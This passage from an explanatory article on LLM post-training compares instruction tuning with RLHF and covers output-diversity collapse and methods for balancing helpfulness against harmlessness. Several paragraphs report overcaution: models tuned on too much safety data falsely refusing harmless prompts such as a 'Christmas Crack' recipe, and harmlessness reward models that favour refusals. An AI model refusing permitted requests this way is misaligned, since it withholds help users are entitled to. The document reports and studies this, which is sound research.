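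RLSR, which used neither human preferences nor verifiable rewards, is evidence that learning from its own answers can help a model even without comparisons. If so, some of the improvement usually credited to human preferences may come from reinforcement learning itself.

### When good demonstrations leave little to add

In one experiment, reinforcement learning brought almost no benefit after training on good demonstrations. Sagtani and Garg (2026), in *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning*, built tasks in which a model diagnoses why a training run on graphics processors has failed. A program grades each answer and can give partial credit. They started with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model that already had general instruction tuning and trained it on 1,200 perfect demonstrations of the task.

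Training on demonstrations raised the average score on the hard test problems from 0.309 to 0.828, and sixty steps of GRPO then raised it to 0.830. Without the demonstrations, the same amount of GRPO reached only 0.325. On the types of problem where the researchers had expected reinforcement learning to help, adding GRPO improved the score over demonstrations alone by 0.22 percentage points (95% confidence interval −0.06 to 0.51). On problems with unfamiliar wording and settings, the improvement was 0.33 points (interval 0.02 to 0.68).

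The demonstrations left room to improve by 17 points on the hard problems. Sagtani and Garg suggest that GRPO couldn't use that room because the remaining errors were too consistent. On 95 of the 160 hard problems that the model hadn't fully solved, three attempts earned the same score. If all eight answers in a GRPO group make the same mistake, they all have an advantage of zero, so training on them doesn't change the model.

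This would also help explain why reinforcement learning did so much more for Olmo 3. After DPO, the 32-billion-parameter Instruct model solved about 23% of AIME problems, so it presumably solved many problems on some attempts but not others. Ettinger and colleagues also discarded any group of answers with identical rewards and sampled replacements. Sagtani and Garg present their explanation as a hypothesis, and other differences could matter as much. They used a small model, a single training run and a short schedule, and their demonstrations were always correct because they came from the program that generated the problems.

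Their rewards were verifiable, so the result bears only indirectly on RLHF. Nobody can generate perfect demonstrations of a comforting letter or a good short story, and people turn to comparisons for tasks like these. A learned reward model would also rarely give eight different answers exactly the same score, so GRPO would have differences to learn from, though some of them would be the reward model's errors.

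## How each method narrows the range of answers

Both instruction tuning and RLHF can make a model's answers to a prompt more alike. Instruction tuning does this when its demonstrations are too uniform, while RLHF can do it even when the comparisons accurately reflect people's disagreements. A model that keeps repeating itself is hard to improve with GRPO, which gets no training signal from eight answers that all contain the same mistake.

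### Matching people or maximising a reward

Suppose a prompt has two reasonable answers, A and B, and 60% of people favour A. If a representative sample of these people write down their favourite, 60% of the demonstrations are A. The instruction-tuned model with the lowest loss then answers A 60% of the time.

A reward model fitted to the same people's comparisons gives A a lead of $\ln(0.6/0.4) = \ln 1.5$, or about 0.41. The formula for the RLHF optimum turns this lead into probabilities. Dividing the optimal probability of A by that of B and taking logarithms gives:

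$$\log \frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)} = \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)} + \frac{r(A) - r(B)}{\beta}$$

If the reference model gives A and B equally often, the policy answers A 60% of the time at $\beta = 1$. At $\beta = 0.1$, A's lead in reward over B counts ten times as much. The odds of A rise from 1.5 to $1.5^{10}$, or about 58 to 1, so the policy answers A 98% of the time even though people's preferences haven't changed.

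| Reference model's share of A | RLHF's share of A, β = 1 | RLHF's share of A, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 98% |
| 60% | 69% | 99% |
| 10% | 14% | 86% |

In the second row, the reference model already matched the public's preferences. RLHF applies the same preferences again, so even at $\beta = 1$ the tuned model favors the popular answers more strongly than the public does.

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call the extreme case preference collapse. With no penalty, the policy gives the majority's answer every time, even if the majority is only 51%. They show that the bias persists even if the reward model represents people's preferences perfectly, so collecting more comparisons wouldn't remove it. They also cite earlier work in which language models often put more than 99% of their probability on the dominant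 opinion.

Their remedy replaces the KL penalty with an entropy bonus, which makes the optimal probabilities proportional to $e^{r}$. In the example, A then gets a probability of 60% regardless of the reference model. A practical version, restricted to responses that resemble natural language, reduced the divergence between the policy and the reward model's preferences by 29% for a Llama 2 model and 41% for a smaller one, but a large gap remained.

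### Early measurements

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, tested whether RLHF narrows a real model's output. They trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on Stiennon and colleagues' Reddit data, then sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 posts. They measured diversity in three ways, by counting distinct word sequences, by comparing meanings using embeddings, and by using a classifier to check how often sentences implied or contradicted each other.

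Kirk and colleagues found that the RLHF model's summaries of the same post were much more alike in wording and meaning than the instruction-tuned model's, though a third measure, based on a classifier, showed no real difference. When they compared summaries of different posts, one per post, the RLHF model's were only slightly more alike. Best-of-16 sampling with a reward model didn't increase the similarity between posts, so the reward model can't be the only cause of that increase.

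On general instructions, the researchers found no meaningful difference in variety between the two methods, but they suspect that their measures, which suit short outputs, work poorly on long answers. A GPT-4 judge also rated RLHF's outputs higher than those from instruction tuning, including on kinds of input absent from training, so the loss of variety came with a gain in quality.

Kirk and colleagues tried to restore diversity by raising the KL penalty, which keeps the policy closer to the more varied instruction-tuned model. Performance fell, as expected, but diversity fell too. The formula implies that a strong enough penalty should bring back the instruction-tuned model's variety, so the trained policy was probably some distance from the optimum.

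### A narrow target

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that the usual objective often has a narrow optimum, so even perfect training would produce a narrow range of answers. They use the same ratio of probabilities as in the example above. If the reference model gives two answers equally often and their rewards differ by 0.1, then at $\beta = 0.001$, a value they describe as common, the optimal policy gives the higher-reward answer more than $10^{43}$ times as often as the other.

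Equal rewards cause a different problem. When a program gives every correct answer the same reward, as in an earlier example, the optimal policy keeps the answers' relative probabilities from the reference model. If the reference model produces one solution 15 times as often as another, the optimal policy does too, whatever the value of $\beta$.

GX-Chen and colleagues showed this by training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to output 1 or 2 at random, with the same reward for both. In all but one of the ordinary runs, the model ended up producing only one of the numbers, usually 1, which it was already more likely to output at the start.

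This is more narrowing than the formula predicts, since 2 should keep its original share relative to 1. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure to narrow to maximising expected reward, and the KL penalty only opposes that pressure. One plausible mechanism is that the more common answer appears in more samples and so gets more of the reinforcement.

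GX-Chen and colleagues raise the reward of good answers that are rare under the reference model, by just enough to make all answers above a quality threshold equally likely under the optimal policy. Many runs then produced 1 and 2 about equally often. On creative prompts, a small Qwen model gave an average of 4.1 or 4.6 distinct kinds of answer with this method, depending on the form of KL penalty, compared with 3.9 or 4.0 with two standard algorithms. The standard errors are around 0.25, so the smaller gain could be noise.

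### Narrow demonstrations

Imitation matched the public's split in the 60/40 example because the demonstrations were a representative sample. But an ordinary dataset might contain the question only once, with answer A, and the loss on that example is lowest when the model always answers A.

The loss also lowers the probability of harmless alternatives, like "great" in the earlier translation example. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) point out in *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* that this continues until the demonstrated token has all the probability. Their alternative, GEM, is built on the idea of stopping once the demonstrated token is the most probable. With a Llama 3.1 model, GEM improved results from repeated sampling by 5 points in chat and 8 points in code generation.

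### Where Olmo 3 lost its variety

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) measured how much output diversity the model lost at each stage of training. They tested 13 versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on 15 tasks, including maths, code, summaries, stories and contested questions, and sampled 16 answers to each prompt.

The study's main measure is semantic diversity, the average distance between the embeddings of two answers, which is zero when all the answers mean the same thing. The Vendi score converts the same embeddings into an effective number of different answers, from 1 to 16. The study also used two of Kirk and colleagues' measures, one for distinct word sequences and one for logical relations between answers.

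The table shows how much each stage changed semantic diversity, as a percentage of the base model's.

| Stage | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning | −62 | −38 |
| DPO | −4 | −23 |
| Reinforcement learning | +4 | −5 |
| Remaining | 38 | 34 |

The effective number of answers fell from about 3.4 to 1.8, although vocabulary often became more varied. On story prompts, the Think model told much the same story in more varied words. Its score for distinct word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while its semantic diversity fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

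Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference between the two columns mainly to the demonstrations. Think learned from the reasoning of only two models, while Instruct's demonstrations came from a wider range of sources. The Instruct line began with Think's instruction-tuned version rather than the base model, and its second round of instruction tuning restored 24 of the 62 points. Instruction tuning can therefore widen a model's range as well as narrow it. Having more sources plausibly contributed, but the two datasets also differed in other ways, such as whether they included reasoning, so the comparison doesn't isolate that effect.

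DPO removed about a tenth of Think's remaining diversity and more than a third of Instruct's. The researchers say it removed less from Think because little was left, but that can't be the full explanation, since the share it removed was also smaller. The two sets of comparisons also differed.

Karouzos and colleagues tested whether writing out reasoning before each answer had made Think's answers more alike. They made the Think models answer directly and report that this restored no diversity, but their figures show an exception for summaries. On news articles, the final Think model's semantic diversity rose from 0.091 to 0.220, not far from the base model's 0.279. The quality of those summaries also fell sharply, so some of the variety may have come from bad ones.

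The study also included models trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model. They kept 93% of the base model's diversity on average, but solved only 50% to 61% of GSM8K's maths problems, compared with 93% for Think. This doesn't refute GX-Chen and colleagues, whose argument is about where training leads if it reaches the optimum. These runs had no KL penalty, so where a program gives every correct answer the same reward, any mixture of correct answers is equally good. The result doesn't refute Kirk and colleagues either, because none of the Olmo 3 stages optimised a reward model trained on human comparisons.

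### When narrowing is wanted

A model that stops making mistakes will usually give less varied answers. If it used to solve a problem half the time and give various wrong answers the other half, removing the errors lowers its diversity but does no harm. To allow for this, Karouzos and colleagues also measured diversity among only the correct answers on six tasks with checkable answers.

The results varied a lot by task. On IFEval, which tests compliance with precise instructions, 83% of the loss of diversity remained among correct answers. The figure was 57% to 64% for maths, 38% for one set of programming problems and under 10% for another. Even on that last set, the Think model's correct solutions were fairly uniform by a measure of program structure.

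Whether variety is useful also depends on how good a single answer is. Sampling 16 answers and choosing the most common raised the base model's score on GSM8K by 24 points and Think's by 0.4. But Think was already right 93% of the time on its first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model, so it lost nothing there by giving less varied answers. On the programming test HumanEval, Instruct solved fewer problems than Think with one attempt (81.2% against 87.7%) but more with 16 (98.2% against 95.7%).

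Variety matters more while a model is still learning. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that the narrowing spreads from questions a model has solved to ones it hasn't. After reinforcement learning, the model gave fewer different answers to unsolved questions than the base model did, even though those are the questions where trying other answers is most useful.

For factual questions, amplifying the majority is often right. In an earlier example, the instruction-tuned model copied its demonstrators' mistake and named Sydney as Australia's capital 10% of the time. If nine in ten labelers prefer Canberra, RLHF with $\beta = 1$ cuts the error rate to about 1.2%. The same arithmetic shrinks a legitimate minority in the 60/40 example.

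A 60/40 split could mean that labelers sometimes misjudge a question with one right answer, or that they have different tastes, and the comparisons don't show which. Amplification removes noise in the first case but removes people's preferences in the second.

The Olmo 3 results suggest that this second kind of loss could be large. On PRISM, a collection of prompts about contested values, Think lost 78% of the base model's semantic diversity. On story prompts, semantic diversity fell by 63%, but judges preferred both final models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. This helps a reader who wants one good story, though many readers may get versions of the same one. The measures can't identify which perspectives or plots disappeared, and the logical measure indicated that the stories still differed in their events.

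### Tuning towards a population

If instruction tuning copies its data, more varied data should make a narrow model more varied. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) tested this by comparing how often two independent answers from a model agree with how often two people's answers agree. In the 60/40 example, two random people give the same answer 52% of the time ($0.6^2 + 0.4^2$). A model that says A 98% of the time agrees with itself about 96% of the time, 1.8 times as often as people agree with each other. The model is too uniform if this ratio is above 1 and too varied if it is below 1.

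They prove that the gap between the two rates of agreement is at most the square root of the KL divergence from the people's distribution to the model's. For example, a divergence of 0.01 limits the gap to 0.1. As the training loss on new data approaches its minimum, the divergence approaches zero, so the model's diversity must approach the population's.

Skobelev and colleagues then tuned four small Gemma and Qwen models on people's answers to three large social surveys. Three of the four started with median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, and with enough data all four models' median ratios came close to 1. On human solutions to programming problems, the starting ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, and tuning moved them towards 1 from both sides.

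Despite an apparent conflict, this is consistent with the Olmo 3 results, because in both cases instruction tuning moved the variety of the model's answers towards that of its training data. The survey data came from thousands of people, while Think's demonstrations came from two models. The remedy requires a representative sample of answers, which few developers have for ordinary requests.

### Steering a narrowed model

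A narrow default does less harm if users can override it. For example, an assistant can suggest recipes with meat by default, as long as it stops when the user mentions being vegan. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, tested whether users can still override a model's defaults after it is trained on one-sided data. Each of their questions offered two reasonable actions that reflected opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. They trained versions of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 to favour one side. They used instruction tuning for all three models, DPO for GPT-4.1 mini and RLHF for Llama 3.1.

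With instruction tuning, the models soon chose the trained side on nearly all new questions, as intended. But under all three methods they became worse at answering from the other side when explicitly told to, even on topics left out of training. Weakening the regularisation in RLHF and DPO made this decline worse. The models kept this ability longer when they answered in their own words, but it eventually declined there too.

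In most of these failures, the model also couldn't identify which of the two answers expressed the requested view, so Dierking and colleagues trained the Llama models a little further on only that identification task. The models' success at following either side rose from near zero to over 90%, while their default answers stayed mostly the same. The identification prompts closely resembled the steering prompts, so some of the recovery may be transfer between similar tasks.

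The experiments used deliberately one-sided data, whereas developers usually train on many objectives at once. But Dierking and colleagues point out that RLHF can push a model to one side even when only a slight majority of annotators favors that side.

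## Training toward a single objective

RLHF can turn a slight majority preference into a near-certainty because it combines people's judgments into one score and then maximises it. That score also has to combine the different qualities people want in an answer. Ouyang and colleagues wanted InstructGPT to be helpful, truthful and harmless, but neither of its training stages had a separate target for each quality.

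### One likelihood, one reward

Instruction tuning maximizes one quantity, the log-probability of the demonstrated answers. A demonstration that explains photosynthesis and one that declines to explain how to poison a neighbour enter the loss in the same way, as tokens to make more probable. The loss doesn't record which quality each should teach.

In RLHF, the reward model gives each answer one number. OpenAI's labelers gave more detailed feedback, rating an output's overall quality from 1 to 7 and answering eleven yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it made things up or gave harmful advice. Ouyang and colleagues used these details to evaluate their models, but they trained the reward model only on rankings, which didn't record whether an answer lost because it was false or because it was rude.

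### Where developers settle the trade-offs

In instruction tuning, someone who writes a demonstration for a risky request has to choose between a full answer, a refusal and something in between, and the model learns to copy that choice. The mix of demonstrations also affects how cautious the model becomes. *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (2023) found that models tuned without safety examples gave harmful answers to many unsafe requests, while models tuned on too many became overly cautious.

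Meta measured this balance for its Llama models by tracking how often a model's answers violated the safety policy and how often it refused harmless prompts. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the 8-billion-parameter model needed a higher proportion of safety data than the 70-billion-parameter one to be comparably safe, so the right mix can differ between models. Meta also reduced false refusals by adding prompts that resembled dangerous ones but had helpful answers. Choosing better examples can therefore ease the trade-off when changing the proportions alone may not.

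An average score can hide some effects of changing the mix of training data. For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta trained six versions of a model on about 900,000 helpfulness examples, plus a different share of about 100,000 safety examples for each version, from none to all. More safety data made the model much safer and left its average helpfulness score unchanged, but it also increased false refusals. These remained rare on ordinary prompts, at about 0.05%, but were much more common on 210 harmless prompts written to look dangerous, such as a request for a "Christmas Crack" recipe.

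In RLHF, the labeling instructions largely determine the objective. InstructGPT's labelers put helpfulness first when labeling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. If a user asks for something risky, a labeler following the training instructions could prefer an answer that complies, while the same labeler following the evaluation instructions could prefer one that declines. The reward model would then learn to score the compliant answer higher, even though the evaluation favors the refusal.

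Ouyang and colleagues said they cared most about truthfulness and harmlessness. They still put helpfulness first in training, because teaching a model to refuse would have required difficult design decisions that they postponed. As a result, their models follow instructions in most cases even when doing so could cause harm, which they acknowledged as perhaps the models' greatest limitation. InstructGPT still won most comparisons under the evaluation instructions, probably because few customer prompts forced a choice between the criteria.

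Even the evaluation instructions didn't always put harmlessness first. Labelers were to choose the more helpful answer if it was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and not about a high-stakes matter such as medical advice. They had to apply these thresholds and exceptions, then record a single verdict.

A developer with separate scores for helpfulness and harm can set the trade-off between them with an explicit weight, $\nu$. Suppose a full answer has a helpfulness reward of 3 and a harm cost of 2, while a refusal has a reward of 0 and a cost of −1. If the total is the reward minus $\nu$ times the cost, the full answer scores $3 - 2\nu$ and the refusal scores $\nu$. Raising $\nu$ from below 1 to above 1 therefore changes which response scores higher, from the full answer to the refusal.

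### The argument that one number is not enough

The argument's premise is that the qualities people want can conflict, and good evidence supports it. In *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026) used DPO to train an instruction-tuned Llama 3 model on different sets of comparisons. The win rates are against the starting model, so its own win rate is 50%.

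| Training | Harmless answers | Helpfulness win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning only | 46.7% | 50.0% |
| DPO for safety | 90.4% | 35.9% |
| DPO for helpfulness | 30.0% | 68.3% |
| DPO for both, on the model's own sampled answers | 99.5% | 54.4% |

Training for helpfulness or safety alone made the other worse. Training for both improved both, but left the helpfulness win rate about 14 points lower than it could have been. Huang and colleagues attribute part of this loss to the prompts. On prompts that were only about safety, over 30% of the model's answers got the lowest helpfulness score, and sampling 64 answers instead of 16 didn't help. When they rewrote prompts to call for both helpfulness and safety, average reward in joint training rose by 4.6%.

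When several qualities are added into one score, a high score on one can make up for a low score on another. Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge*, argue that some losses should not be offset this way. For example, a hospital might never accept a breach of patient privacy in exchange for a quicker briefing. They also argue that one cannot tell from a single score whether a model became safer by becoming less useful, or more useful by breaking a rule.

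To illustrate what ordinary scores miss, Bao and colleagues wrote 91 prompts with conflicting goals, legitimate disagreement or missing information, and gave them to four models. By their criteria, only 13.7% of the 364 answers recognised the difficulty and handled it properly. Some of the others looked acceptably cautious but never asked whether the user had authorisation. This supports their complaint about evaluation, but it is weak evidence about training because they didn't compare these models with others trained on several separate rewards.

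Their remaining premise is mathematical. A weighted sum can never select certain compromises, whatever the weights.

### Three models and a coin

Suppose a developer has trained three models and scored each one on helpfulness and harmlessness. With a weight of $w$ on helpfulness and $1-w$ on harmlessness, the totals are:

| Model | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | $w = 0.3$ | $w = 0.5$ | $w = 0.7$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
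| X | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.41 | 0.55 | 0.69 |
| Y | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Z | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.41 |

Whatever the weights, Y's total is 0.5 and the better of X and Z has at least 0.55, so Y never has the highest total. Yet Y is a sensible choice for a developer who wants the most helpful model with a harmlessness of at least 0.4, because X doesn't meet that requirement and Z is less helpful than Y.

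But the developer could also flip a coin for each prompt to decide whether X or Z answers it. Both qualities would then average 0.55, which is better than Y on each. If the requirement applies only to the average, using X for five prompts in seven and Z for the other two is even better. Average harmlessness is then exactly 0.4, and average helpfulness rises to 0.7.

A language model already samples its answers at random, so it could in principle learn to imitate such a mixture. This weakens the mathematical premise considerably, because when every mixture is available, there is always a weighted sum on which no policy scores higher than the best mixture, although other policies may tie with it. The difficulty returns if the network cannot learn the mixture or the developer will not accept it.

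There are good reasons not to accept it. If the harmlessness score measures how safe each answer is, the coin gives half the users an answer that scores 0.2, and those users don't benefit from the safe answers other people get. Someone who wants a dangerous answer can also keep asking, with a 97% chance of getting X at least once in five attempts. This might be tolerable for a matter of tone, but when the question is about drug doses or making a weapon, each answer has to be safe enough by itself.

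(If harmlessness is instead the share of answers that are safe, Y gives unsafe answers half the time too, and the coin is simply better.)

### Any consistent ranking fits in one number

Defenders of a single reward can reply that the problem comes from the weighted sum rather than the use of a single number. Suppose someone can rank every possible answer to a prompt from worst to best, with ties allowed but no cycles. Numbering the answers in that order produces a reward that matches every judgment. This works even for someone who puts safety first and uses helpfulness only to break ties.

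Suppose the reward equals helpfulness when harmlessness is at least 0.4, and −1 otherwise. Of the three models, Y then gets 0.5, Z gets 0.2 and X gets −1, so maximizing this single number selects Y over the other two and over the coin, which averages −0.4. A reward model trained on overall verdicts could learn a rule like this, since nothing requires it to add up separate qualities.

The reply is right about rankings of answers, but RLHF maximises average reward, so the sizes of the gaps between rewards matter as well as their order. If the penalty for harmful answers is fixed, however large, some gain in helpfulness will justify a small enough increase in the chance of harm. Someone who rejects every such trade-off cannot express that view as an average of fixed rewards.

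A group's judgments may also be inconsistent even when each member's are consistent. Suppose a third of labelers rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst, a third rank them B, C, A, and a third rank them C, A, B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. The Bradley-Terry model fits these comparisons best by giving all three answers the same reward, so it predicts an even split for each pair, although every pair splits two to one.

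Most importantly, the reply establishes only that a suitable number exists, not who chooses it. Ouyang and colleagues note that a customer may want a model that keeps people on a platform for as long as possible, while those people may not want that. They conclude that no system can suit everyone's preferences at once, and that averaging labelers' preferences may be wrong when an answer mainly affects a minority.

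It also leaves open whether the weights should vary by user. A security researcher and a burglar might send the same request for code that finds weaknesses in a system, and a reward that depends only on the prompt and the answer gives both the same score for the same answer. Honest users can also prefer different weights. If half of them give helpfulness a weight of 0.9 and the other half give it 0.1, averaging their rewards is the same as using a weight of 0.5, which none of them prefers. If everyone gets X, the first half values it at 0.83 and the second half at only 0.27.

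### Separate reward models

Meta trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety. On held-out comparisons, they agreed with annotators at the following rates.

| Reward model | Helpfulness comparisons | Safety comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 63.2% | 62.8% |
| Safety | 56.2% | 64.5% |

The helpfulness model was clearly better at judging helpfulness, but the safety model led by less than two points on safety. Each had also trained on some of the other kind of data. *Llama 2* suggests that separate models have an easier task because a combined model must also learn to tell dangerous prompts from safe ones. The figures fit that explanation but don't test it, since they include no combined model.

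For reinforcement learning, Meta reduced the two scores to one. If a prompt carried a safety tag, or the answer's safety score was below 0.15, the reward came from the safety model. Otherwise it came from the helpfulness model. Although this isn't a weighted sum, it doesn't favour a compromise either. Given three answers with the scores of X, Y and Z, the highest reward would go to Z on a tagged prompt and to X on any other. On Meta's test set, 89% of the answers below the 0.15 threshold were unsafe, but the threshold caught only 55% of the unsafe answers.

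Separate reward models remained in use. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), a 70-billion-parameter model scored helpfulness, and an 8-billion-parameter model, trained on experts' judgments of adversarial prompts, scored safety.

A safety score is a poor guide on its own, because refusing is often the easiest way to earn a high one. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) reports that, on one test, six small reward models trained for harmlessness judged 97% to 100% of the prompts that a model should refuse correctly, but only 3% to 8% of the harmless prompts that sounded dangerous. A reward model that always preferred refusals would score about the same.

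### Constraints in place of weights

Ouyang and colleagues suggested another approach, maximising reward while allowing only a small number of harmful answers. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) put a version of this into practice in *Safe RLHF*.

Labelers first marked each answer as safe or unsafe, checking it against 14 categories of harm, and then ranked the answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. If a model is asked how to become a serial killer, for example, a labeler can rank a detailed reply as more helpful and a refusal as more harmless without having to choose between them. Agreement among labelers was 69.0% for helpfulness and 66.5% for safety, compared with 61.7% when they had to give one overall preference. Some of the disagreement in ordinary comparisons may therefore come from different priorities rather than careless labeling.

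The helpfulness rankings trained an ordinary reward model $R$. The harmlessness rankings trained a cost model $C$, which gives higher scores to more harmful answers. The cost model's loss has extra terms that use the safety labels to push the scores of unsafe answers above zero and those of safe answers below it. Zero therefore marks the boundary between safe and unsafe answers, a threshold that an ordinary reward doesn't have.

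Ideally, every answer would have a cost of at most zero. Dai and colleagues found this too hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they constrained the average:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}[R(x,y)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[C(x,y)] + d \leq 0$$

The constant $d$ makes the limit stricter or looser. In training, the policy maximises $R - \lambda C$. The weight $\lambda$ adjusts automatically, rising while the average cost is over the limit and falling once the policy meets it.

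Dai and colleagues applied three rounds of this method to Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model. The share of answers that labelers marked as harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. In human ratings, the model gained 364 Elo points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness, which on the usual Elo scale would mean beating the original model about 89% and 80% of the time. The constraint wasn't the only cause of these improvements, since each round also added new comparisons, and from the second round researchers added prompts designed to make the model fail.

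Comparing the adjustable weight with fixed weights comes closer to isolating its effect. The researchers tried seven fixed weights on the cost, from 0.01 to 100. The five more extreme weights improved one quality at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance, but GPT-4 still judged the results worse than those from the adjustable weight.

It isn't obvious why adjusting the weight during training did better than the fixed weights Dai and colleagues tried. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) shows that when every possible policy is available, the best one for a given $\lambda$ is the usual RLHF optimum with $R - \lambda C$ as the reward. The constraint therefore leads to a policy that some fixed weight would also have produced. In practice, its advantage is that the developer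 can state an acceptable level of harm and let training find the weight. Dai and colleagues may have missed the best fixed weight, which could lie between the ones they tried, or changing the weight may help a real network train.

The automatic adjustment can also be unstable, because the policy and the weight each change in response to the other. Li and colleagues give a simple example in which the two spiral away from the solution. Averaging over the whole run can still give the right answer, but developers deploy the last version of a model. Their method bases each update on a prediction of the next one, and they prove that under certain conditions the last version approaches the optimum.

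A limit on average cost can be met even when some answers are harmful. Four answers with costs of −3, −3, −3 and 8 average −0.25, which meets a limit of zero, although the last answer is harmful. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) instead defines safety for each prompt and answer separately. Safe RLHF also does not guarantee that the trained model meets even the average limit. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) raises this objection and adds a probabilistic guarantee. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes a method that constrains the whole distribution of costs, not only its average.

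The same approach works for qualities other than safety. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (Agnihotri, 2025) presents MOPO, which maximises one objective while keeping the others above adjustable thresholds. For the three models above, a minimum harmlessness of 0.1 selects X, 0.4 selects Y and 0.6 selects Z. Somebody still has to choose the minimum, although it is easier to explain to the public than a weight.

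### Letting the weights vary

Training a separate model for every combination of weights that people might want on the objectives would take a lot of compute. Rewarded Soups trains only one model per objective, all from the same starting point, and then averages their parameters using the weights a user prefers. Unlike picking one of the models at random, averaging produces a new model, which might balance the objectives within a single answer. Panacea trains one model that takes the weights as an input through a small set of added parameters. Rewards-in-Context, a related method, puts the desired reward scores in the prompt.

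*Beyond Compromise* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared some of these methods on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, with equal weights on helpfulness and harmlessness. A language model's ratings of the two qualities averaged 6.18 for Rewarded Soups, 6.49 for Rewards-in-Context and 7.49 for the paper's own method. But the model labelled as trained only for helpfulness scored lower on helpfulness (3.57) than the one labelled as trained only for harmlessness (5.79). The labels may be swapped, so the exact figures deserve some caution. A comparison at equal weights also doesn't test the main attraction of these methods, which is that users can change the weights without retraining.

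A user who could set the weight on harmlessness to zero would have an unsafe model, so the developer must still limit how far users can change the weight on each objective.

MaxMin-RLHF keeps one model for everybody but looks after the group that it serves worst. It learns a reward $r_g$ for each group $g$ of people with similar preferences, then trains the policy to maximise the lowest group average:

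$$\max_\pi\; \min_g\; \mathbb{E}[r_g(x,y)]$$

In the earlier example, half the users give helpfulness a weight of 0.9 and half give it 0.1. The worse-off half gets 0.27 under either X or Z. Both halves get 0.5 under Y, so Y is the best of the three. The coin is better than Y because it gives both halves 0.55 on average.

The reply about consistent rankings doesn't cover this objective, which ranks a coin flip between X and Z above either answer. No fixed reward per answer can produce that ranking, because the coin flip's expected reward is the average of the two rewards, which is never greater than the larger one. However, someone has to decide which groups count, and a very small group with unusual preferences could make the model worse for everyone else. RLHF has the opposite problem because it tends to amplify majority preferences.

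### Updates that pull in different directions

An objective can also get worse during training even though its weight is positive. Suppose a model is trained to write summaries that are both good and short, with weights of 0.8 and 0.2, and the two losses have gradients of length 1 whose inner product is −0.6. A small step down the gradient of the weighted loss improves quality at a rate of $0.8 - 0.2 \times 0.6 = 0.68$. Conciseness changes at a rate of $0.2 - 0.8 \times 0.6 = -0.28$, so it gets worse.

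*Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces RACO, a method developed for DPO that corrects the step. It looks for a nearby direction that does more for whichever objective is doing worst. In this example, a correction toward conciseness, half as long as the original step, changes the rates to 0.47 and 0.07, so both qualities improve. Chen and colleagues found that such corrections could favour the less important objective too much, so they cap each objective's share of the correction at its weight.

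A test of RACO used Stiennon and colleagues' Reddit summaries and counted the shorter summary in each pair as the winner for conciseness. When the two qualities were weighted unequally, the two rival methods generally improved the more heavily weighted one but worsened the other, while RACO improved both.

However, the possible improvement is limited. The test measured the probability that a model's scores gave to the right winner of each pair, once for quality and once for conciseness. In 60% of the pairs, the better summary was the longer one, so the two probabilities added up to 1 and an improvement in one was a loss in the other. Even with perfect results on the other 40%, no training method could raise the overall average of the two measures above 0.7.

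With GPT-5.1 as the judge, RACO's answers to safety questions had win rates of 43% to 79% against rival methods, depending on the model, the rival and the weights given to each objective. Chen and colleagues attribute the weaker results to the judge's instructions, which put harmlessness first, whereas RACO sometimes accepted slightly less harmlessness for much more helpfulness. The evaluation therefore didn't always weight the objectives as training did.

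Chen and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, any point where RACO settles is a stationary point of the original weighted loss, meaning that the loss's gradient is zero there. RACO therefore mainly changes the path training takes to a stationary point. That path can still affect the result, because a neural network's loss may have many stationary points, and some are better than others.

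Tan and colleagues take nearly the opposite approach. Their method allows a loss on one objective when the others gain enough, on the theory that avoiding every conflict leaves the model stuck at a poor compromise. In their test, it scored 7.49, compared with 7.03 for a method that looks for updates acceptable for all objectives. Nobody has yet shown which approach is better in general.

### A different checker for each task

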